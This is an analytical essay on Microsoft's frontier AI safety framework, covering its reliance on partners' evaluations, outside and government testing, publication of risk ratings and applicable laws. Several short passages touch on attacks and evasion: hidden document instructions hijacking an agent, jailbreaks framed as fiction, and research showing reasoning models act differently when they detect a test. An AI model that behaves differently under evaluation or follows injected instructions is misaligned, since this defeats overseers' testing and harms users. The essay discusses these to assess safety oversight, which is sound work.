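Microsoft does test other developers' models, but mostly under its wider Responsible AI rules. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its AI Red Team, a central group that simulates attacks independently of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024. These covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service that year and every release of Microsoft's own Phi models. The team also tested new kinds of input and output, such as video and audio, and began using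 outside tools for its cybersecurity exercises. By 2025 it was carrying out more than 100 operations a year.

This is evidence against the view that Microsoft just takes OpenAI's word. But red teamers look for ways to make a model misbehave, and they may stop once they have found enough for engineers to fix. To rate a model, testers must establish the most it could help an attacker and compare that with a written threshold. Microsoft's account of the red team's year gives the number of operations and the kinds of model involved, but not what the team concluded about any model's ability to help with weapons.

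Microsoft also measures risks automatically, using a method described in its G7 report. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test, and another marks the answers against instructions that human experts wrote. In 2024 Microsoft extended this testing to false information about elections and to copied material such as song lyrics and news. Other categories included violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate. These tests suit a consumer chatbot, but they are weak evidence of whether a model could help a trained chemist solve a production problem. Microsoft has since moved closer to the framework's concerns. Its 2026 transparency report says that it added benchmarks for skill in biology research and paid more attention to offensive cyber risks, though it does not link this work to particular partners' models.

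In the past year the company also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for everything it builds. The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for Microsoft's own technology and a Deployer Chapter for applications it obtains from others. The Deployer Chapter relies heavily on the original developer. Staff read the developer's documentation on what the application can do, where it fails and how people might misuse it. They then assess the risks of Microsoft's planned use, record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, and monitor the application after launch. If the planned use falls into a category Microsoft restricts, the deployment cannot proceed.

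Microsoft explains the separate chapter partly by the difference in "available context on responsible development practices", and so concedes that it knows less about how other companies built their products.

A partner's model sold on its own does not fit neatly into either the Deployer Chapter, which covers third-party applications, or the Developer Chapter, which covers first-party technology. If Microsoft builds OpenAI's model into Copilot, the Developer Chapter applies because Copilot is a Microsoft application. If Microsoft sells the same model to programmers on Foundry, the model is neither a Microsoft technology nor a finished application. Microsoft may deal with it through the rules for Foundry, which is a Microsoft platform. The company says that its requirements apply consistently across the models it develops and deploys, but the published summary does not explain how.

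### Arguments about trusting the developer's tests

No named analyst appears to have criticised Microsoft specifically for relying on its partners' evaluations. The closest published point comes from Stelling and colleagues, who say that assessments like theirs could be useful to companies that build other developers' models into their products, because these companies may inherit operational or legal risks. The point applies equally to a company that relies on the developer's own tests when it sells a model.

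The main argument for relying on the developer is that it has more access to the model. To find out the most a model can do, testers may need to fine-tune it, remove its refusals and examine versions from before the safety training, all of which the developer can do. A company that receives only the finished product may see the model refuse a task and learn nothing about whether it could have done it. The developer also knows which skills improved during training and where problems are likely. If every company that sold a model repeated the full assessment, the cost would be large and most of the results would be the same.

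SaferAI's scores give this argument some support, since OpenAI's framework scored higher than Microsoft's on both governance and risk treatment. On paper, a model that goes through OpenAI's process is subject to more precise commitments than it would be under Microsoft's. The argument is weaker for smaller developers. If one has published no safety framework, customers have no thresholds to consult, and Microsoft's framework does not supply any.

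Access does not remove the developer's conflict of interest. A developer with a launch date has a reason to choose the lower of two plausible risk ratings, and a second company could notice when it does. OpenAI's leadership may also accept risks that would block a release under Microsoft's rules. Microsoft could then sell an OpenAI model that it could not have released as its own, without anyone at Microsoft having to argue that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

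Microsoft's second opinion would not be disinterested either, since its partnership with OpenAI gives it a commercial interest in new releases. The two companies came closest to making decisions together through their joint Deployment Safety Board, which the framework does not mention.

The other argument is that Microsoft adds safeguards around the model, though how strong this argument is depends on the product. One of Microsoft's case studies concerns Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Reviewers tested whether hidden instructions in a document could hijack the agent. The agent can reach only the data its user can already reach, and it needs the user's permission for actions such as sending a message. These checks address dangers that arise from Microsoft's software, so the model's developer may never see them.

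They are much less relevant to a customer who buys direct access to a model on Foundry and wants help with a cyberattack. In that case, Microsoft depends on its terms of use, abuse monitoring, and filters that detect harmful requests and attempts to get around the rules. These measures can stop many attackers, but to decide how strong they need to be, Microsoft has to know how dangerous the model would be without them. For a partner's model, that information comes mainly from the partner.

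Microsoft researchers have found reasons for caution about partners' test results. They found that models trained to reason behave differently when they detect a test, and comply more often with harmful requests that seem hypothetical or without consequences. In other work, they found that using one AI system to mark another's answers, a common way to score safety tests, can lead to unreliable conclusions. A partner's refusal rate therefore means little without the wording of the prompts and the method of marking. The framework does not require Microsoft to obtain either from a developer whose model it sells. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has had an information-sharing agreement among its members since 2025, which could help, but the agreement does not require them to share test results for a particular model.

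### Outside testers for Microsoft's own models

Microsoft wrote in 2025 that evaluations of its own models for the tracked capabilities would involve qualified outside experts "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues cite that phrase as an example of language that leaves companies free to decide important matters later. Microsoft did not say what would make outside testing appropriate, or who would decide.

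The 2026 version answers the second question by giving the decision to internal experts outside the development team. The decision no longer rests with the people who have the most to lose from a bad result, although the experts work for the same company and presumably know its launch plans. Microsoft also says the outside work should suit "the risk profile of the model", but this still sets no minimum. A model rated high could go through mitigation and release without any outside test if the experts thought one unnecessary.

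The kind of access outside evaluators get matters as much as whether Microsoft invites them. Microsoft either lets them send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) or has them review Microsoft's own tests.

Suppose Microsoft's own testers fine-tuned a model on chemistry papers and found that it gave meaningful help with a known nerve agent. An outside chemist with ordinary API access might see only refusals and report that the model was safe. A chemist who reviewed the internal tests would learn about the finding, but would have to trust that Microsoft had run the right experiments, much as Microsoft must when it reads OpenAI's results. Microsoft could combine the two arrangements and let outsiders fine-tune the model, but it does not commit to doing so.

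Microsoft has used outside specialists fairly widely in practice, though its framework promises little. In the year before its 2026 transparency report, it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and attack testing, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The totals do not show how many of Microsoft's models the specialists tested, how long they had or whether a release ever changed as a result.

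A newer programme, the External Red Team Alliance, gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research on AI safety and security. Microsoft hopes the laboratories will also contribute directly to its testing. Unrestricted funding protects their independence, but it also means Microsoft cannot count on any of them to examine a given model before launch.

### Agreements with government institutes

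On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with two government bodies that test advanced AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that the work includes testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards. The US agreements are a memorandum of understanding with CAISI and a research agreement with NIST, and the UK one is a collaboration agreement with AISI.

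Much of the work concerns evaluation methods. Microsoft will develop shared datasets and procedures with the Americans for testing how systems fail and how people might misuse them. It will study with the British how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive conversations. It has also signed agreements with Australia, on risks such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and with Singapore, on subjects including the security of AI agents.

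Microsoft argues that it could not do the national security testing alone, because the institutes and the agencies they work with "uniquely" hold the necessary expertise. This is a strong reason to involve them, and it weakens the case for leaving evaluations to the developer. If Microsoft needs government specialists to judge whether its models could help with weapons, OpenAI probably does too. Microsoft's agreements cover Microsoft's models, so OpenAI would have to give the institutes access to its own.

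Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CAISI expected to evaluate models before deployment. Microsoft's announcement mentions joint testing but not whether it happens before release, and its transparency report says only that government evaluators "can help examine" its models. The announcement does not oblige Microsoft to wait for results, fix what the institutes find or submit every new model. The framework, published three months before the announcement, mentions neither institute. Government testers could count as the "qualified third parties" it allows, in which case Microsoft's internal experts would decide when to involve them.

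### Publishing the results

SaferAI gave Microsoft some credit for promising to publish its results. The framework's 2026 version goes slightly further by requiring a model's documentation to include a summary of the evaluation results, the deeper capability assessment and the mitigations. A customer could compare this summary with the written thresholds and ask why, for example, a model that completed two days' work without help was rated medium.

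The promise covers only models that go through the framework, so Microsoft does not have to publish a risk classification for an OpenAI model it sells. Customers have to rely on OpenAI's publications and Microsoft's product documents. Microsoft reports that it has published 20 of these documents, called "cards", for applications and platforms since January 2026. The cards explain what a product can do, where it fails and which precautions are up to the customer. They are useful to a company deciding how to configure Copilot, but they do not have to include Microsoft's assessment of the underlying model's dangers.

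Microsoft has also not promised to publish what outside testers find. Under the framework, it discloses "the extent to which and how" they took part, where applicable. After the government agreements, it promised to share what it learns as the partnerships progress. A laboratory could disagree with Microsoft's rating, and the public record might show only that the laboratory took part. Microsoft could address this by promising to let testers publish their own conclusions after a security review, which would do Microsoft little harm when the testers agreed with its rating.

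## Whether Microsoft should be judged as a frontier developer

The seriousness of the gaps in Microsoft's framework depends partly on whether Microsoft is a frontier developer. A modest document covering its own smaller models may be enough if it mainly distributes models that other developers have already tested. But if it trains models close to the frontier and sells them through Foundry and Copilot, assessors have little reason to judge it more leniently than OpenAI or Anthropic.

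### The case for a lighter standard and the case against

Hardly anyone defends either position in its pure form. No named analyst appears to have written that Microsoft deserves a light framework because it sells other companies' models. The nearest published argument is Microsoft's own claim that a framework should be "targeted and proportional". Microsoft wants to identify highly capable models early "without imposing requirements on less capable models", and it notes that it optimises many of its models for speed and efficiency. This argument depends on a model's capability, whatever the company's line of business. It would excuse a small speech model from expensive testing at any company, but it would not excuse a strong model trained by Microsoft.

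In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the frameworks that appeared around the February 2025 summit. He found Amazon's account of automated AI research confused, but thought this understandable because Amazon was not training frontier models. He made no such allowance for Microsoft.

SaferAI takes the stricter position in practice, because it scored Microsoft on the same 65 criteria, with the same weights, as Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft received 18 percent, the median of the twelve companies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times Microsoft's result.

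Microsoft has not asked to be judged more leniently as a distributor. In the 2026 version of its framework, it traces the framework to promises made by "Microsoft and fifteen other AI labs".

A lighter standard is easier to defend for capability thresholds than for governance. A company that has never trained a dangerous model will struggle to write precise thresholds because it has nothing to calibrate them on, but it can still name a risk committee, hire an outside auditor and set a minimum rank for the delegates who approve releases. Microsoft's lack of a risk committee and an outside auditor is therefore harder to excuse than its vague phrases about "meaningful uplift".

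Even the excuse about calibration is weaker for Microsoft than for most companies outside the frontier, because it has the strongest OpenAI models on its own cloud. Its testers could rate one of them from low to critical and learn where their descriptions of those levels are unclear or wrong. Waiting is also a problem because the Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds before a model reaches them, and a company that writes its rules only after training a frontier model will be writing them with a launch date in view.

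### Mowshowitz's verdict on the 2025 version

Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised" by Microsoft's framework. He liked that it combined a computing threshold with a list of general abilities, that it also applied whenever Microsoft expected frontier capabilities, and that testing ran throughout training. He accepted the "holistic" final rating as partly unavoidable, since readers always have to rely on the spirit of such documents. He thought the definition of high autonomy, which refers to several days of human labour, was "pretty damn good". In his view, the critical level describes a world so close to runaway AI progress that the high level is the one that matters for release.

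He doubted that the framework would be enforced, because he saw no practical barrier if management decided to get around it, and he summed up the governance section as "executives are in charge". He thought Microsoft offered less detail on security than Amazon and largely asked for trust, which he hesitated to give because of Microsoft's track record. The section on safety mitigations did not give him confidence, although he credited the promise to hold back a model until the company had worked out how to make it safe.

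SaferAI agrees with Mowshowitz about Amazon's stronger security but not about Meta. Mowshowitz thought that Amazon and Microsoft took the process seriously, while Meta's framework "reeks with disdain for the whole process". SaferAI gave Meta a slightly higher score than Microsoft. Mowshowitz was asking whether a company seemed to mean what it wrote, even if the document was vague, whereas SaferAI counted the company's commitments, even if they were grudging.

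Sincerity is harder for an outsider to check, and the people responsible for it can leave. Mowshowitz's praise also applies less well to the current 2026 version, which dropped two of the features he singled out, the computing threshold and the rule for models that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities.

### Who gets graded

Assessors disagree over whether Microsoft belongs in their comparisons at all, largely because they select companies in different ways.

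| Assessment | How it selects companies | What it judges | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Published a safety framework | Which elements the policies share, without marks | Included |
| SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Published a safety framework | The written commitments | Included |
| Future of Life Institute | Strongest models, continued investment, region | Commitments and actual practice | Left out |

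The Future of Life Institute did not include Microsoft among the eight companies it graded in December 2025. The July 2026 edition of its assessment added Mistral, the French developer, but left Microsoft out again. The selection rule in that edition favours companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or did so in the past and still invest in new ones. The institute consulted Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026, considered investment, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

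The rule is reasonable but has odd results. The institute tells four of its nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework, so it grades companies without one while leaving out Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which have published theirs. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten on the selection date. Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Microsoft could not qualify on regional grounds because North America already had five companies.

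Readers can't infer from the omission how the institute views Microsoft's newest models. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June, more than seven weeks after the leaderboard date and one day before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

The institute examines things that cannot be learned from reading the framework, so readers learn less about Microsoft when it is left out. One of the institute's six domains covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models, "not stated commitments". Others cover how firms respond to serious incidents, what military work they accept and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Neither METR's comparison nor SaferAI's study grades Microsoft on these matters.

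Microsoft might have done well for keeping its pledge to pause unilaterally. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning theirs. But the reviewers also complained that frameworks lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, and Microsoft's framework has neither.

Two other scorecards are less useful for judging Microsoft today. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch, his assessment of how AI companies try to avert catastrophic risks, on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any assessment of Microsoft in it therefore predates both the framework's 2026 version and MAI-Thinking-1. The Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on their promises, but Mowshowitz thinks its grades are too close together and Meta's is far too high.

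No assessor appears to have published a new assessment of Microsoft that considers its in-house models. SaferAI could be the exception. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the 18 percent from December may not be its latest score.

### From customer to competitor

When Microsoft wrote the 2025 version, its contract with OpenAI restricted what it could build. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the original 2019 partnership barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. The two companies lifted these limits when they revised the agreement in late 2025. In June 2026, Suleyman told Microsoft's developer conference that the company had been formally free to pursue superintelligence (AI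 far beyond human ability) for only about six months, and that it was "very early days".

The best argument for having judged the 2025 version leniently is that Microsoft was writing rules for models that its contract may have stopped it from building. That argument no longer applied once the contract was revised, three months before Microsoft published the 2026 version.

Microsoft has since said that it is building "a superintelligence lab", according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Moves Beyond OpenAI With 7 New AI Models* (2026). In July, Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reported that Microsoft was routing some app features to its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft intends to build all the frontier models it releases by 2030, though the OpenAI partnership continues and still supports Copilot.

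ETV Bharat reports that, with the June launch, developers can get the MAI models through three outside platforms, OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, and can fine-tune the weights directly for the first time. Those platforms now depend on Microsoft's testing much as Microsoft depends on OpenAI's. Under the framework, access to fine-tuning is a reason to repeat the deeper capability assessment, so customers and platforms have reason to ask what that assessment found.

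On the evidence Microsoft AI published in June, its flagship model, MAI-Thinking-1, was still behind the best models. It scored below the best reported result on all eight tests of mathematics, science and coding that Microsoft AI used to compare it with leading models. The table shows four of these tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
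| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 84.2 | GPT-5.4, 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 73.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 52.8 | Kimi K2.6, 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 46.0 | GPT-5.4, 75.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro is the only one of the eight benchmarks on which every model in the comparison scored below 70 percent, the framework's limit for a screening benchmark. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 5.8 points below the leading model on it. On these results, MAI-Thinking-1 would not have qualified for the deeper capability assessment under the 2025 definition.

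By November, Microsoft was claiming much more. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. It also claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, on tests it chose. If they hold up, Microsoft is more than a distributor in coding and cybersecurity. The low price also matters for safety. If Microsoft's safeguards failed, an attacker could make about fifty times as many attempts with MAI Cyber 2 Flash as with GPT-6 Astra on the same budget.

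### Models released without a published rating

In its framework, Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, but two releases from 2026 came without a published rating.

Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Thinking-1 refers customers to the technical report for safety results. The report describes extensive safety testing and red teaming. Microsoft's red teamers and hired annotators worked through more than 2,170 attack scenarios in 25 policy categories, each over five to ten turns of conversation. They found recurring tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction, and the developers used the findings to retrain the model. Across the priority categories, attacks succeeded about 22 percent less often by the end.

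This work measures only whether the model refuses. The exercise also left out tasks in which the model uses tools, which Microsoft's framework lists as one way to draw out a model's full abilities. In its account of independent testing, Microsoft AI says that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release".

Microsoft may have had good grounds to stop there, since its framework required no deeper test or rating if screening showed that the model did not lead the field. But Microsoft AI does not give this explanation in its discussion of safety, so readers cannot tell whether MAI-Thinking-1 passed the screening, was exempt from it or went through tests that Microsoft kept private.

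MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft released on 27 July, is a harder case because Microsoft built it to find and fix security flaws. It is a small model, with 5 billion active parameters, fine-tuned from a coding model. The framework's six general benchmarks could easily miss such a narrow model.

Microsoft tested it far more directly than its framework requires at the screening stage. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes four stages of work by the company's AI Red Team:

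- benchmarks for writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure and building complete exploits, run on an isolated network
- automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations
- hands-on attempts by security experts to bring out the model's abilities, including in realistic workflows
- an assessment by an independent third party

Microsoft AI calls the first-stage benchmarks "leading indicators", the framework's term, but they are direct tests. The framework says only that Microsoft intends to adopt such tests later. Microsoft also limited the model to approved customers of MDASH, its system for scanning code with several AI models. In this case, Microsoft did more than it had promised in writing, which supports Mowshowitz's impression that the company takes the matter seriously.

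The published results are still hard to relate to the framework. The outside assessors reported "no critical-severity findings", but Microsoft AI does not name the assessors or explain the scale. Even if "critical" matches the framework's highest rating, the model could still be rated high, which also blocks release until Microsoft has reduced the risk.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft should rate the model or the system around it. On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits. But it replaced 80 percent of the existing models in the MDASH system and helped raise that system's score on CyberGym, a test of analysing real software flaws, from 88.4 to 95.95 percent. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reports that the model handles 90 percent of the tasks and passes the hardest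 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

A rating of Microsoft's small model alone would give little information about a system that combines it with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.4 would not cover that system either. Testing the small model with tools might capture some of the system's behavior, but the framework has no rule for systems that combine Microsoft's model with a partner's.

### What the laws require

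Mowshowitz argued that voluntary promises make sense only if there are few companies, they are willing, outsiders can see what they do, and someone is ready to intervene. In early 2025, Mowshowitz thought the United States lacked the transparency outsiders would need. Lawmakers have since required some of it, making parts of companies' frameworks legally binding. How far these requirements apply to Microsoft depends mainly on how much computing power it uses.

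California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

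Microsoft easily exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold, but it may not have trained a large enough model. MAI-Thinking-1 used roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, far below the California law's compute threshold. Unless Microsoft has started training a much larger model, which is quite possible given its plans, the law may not require it to have a framework. In that case, Microsoft could not be fined under SB 53 for breaking its framework's promises either.

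Microsoft tied the scope of the 2026 version to these laws, so the same threshold may also determine which models it screens. If MAI-Thinking-1 falls below every legal threshold for frontier models, the 2026 screening rule did not clearly cover it. The 2025 version probably would have, since it applied to any model Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities, and a flagship from a superintelligence programme fits that description. Microsoft still writes that its framework assesses its "most advanced AI models". That is difficult to reconcile with the 2026 rule, because it suggests that Microsoft should have screened its flagship whatever the law required.

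The European Union's threshold is lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The estimate for MAI-Thinking-1 leaves out reinforcement learning, and the model would exceed the threshold if that stage used about 40 percent as much computing power as the earlier training. A provider of such a model has to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's Code of Practice, which Microsoft has signed, sets out how to do this and asks providers for a safety framework. For a model below the threshold, only the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply.

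Microsoft already accepts the role of developer under EU law. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) identifies Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited as the developer of a coding model that went on the EU market on 2 June. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, to publish a summary of its training data. The same document describes MAI-Thinking-1 as "coming soon to the EU", so the question of systemic risk will become more pressing once Microsoft sells its flagship there. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can fine these providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Microsoft's size, that is a far larger fine than California's $1 million.

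New York's RAISE Act builds on California's approach. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so Microsoft revised its framework almost a year before that date. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law, SB 315, alongside the New York and California laws, but Microsoft does not mention it in its change log.

Under these laws, Microsoft has no developer's duties for an OpenAI model that it sells unchanged, because those duties fall on the company that trained the model. Legislators have therefore chosen roughly the lighter standard for distributors, which hardly anyone defends in print. A company that modifies a model heavily can become responsible for it. Microsoft's threshold for fine-tuning, a third of the computing power used to train the original model, follows the European Commission's guidelines on when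 that happens.

Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to write them vaguely. Under SB 53, a company's legal exposure depends partly on the wording of its own framework, so a prosecutor can test every precise promise. SaferAI rewards a company for committing to a number, a deadline or a named committee, but a cautious lawyer would advise against all three. The Act limits how vague a framework can be by listing topics it must address. These include the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents, and Microsoft expanded its coverage of all three in 2026. They also include the risks of using a model inside the company, which Microsoft's framework barely covers.
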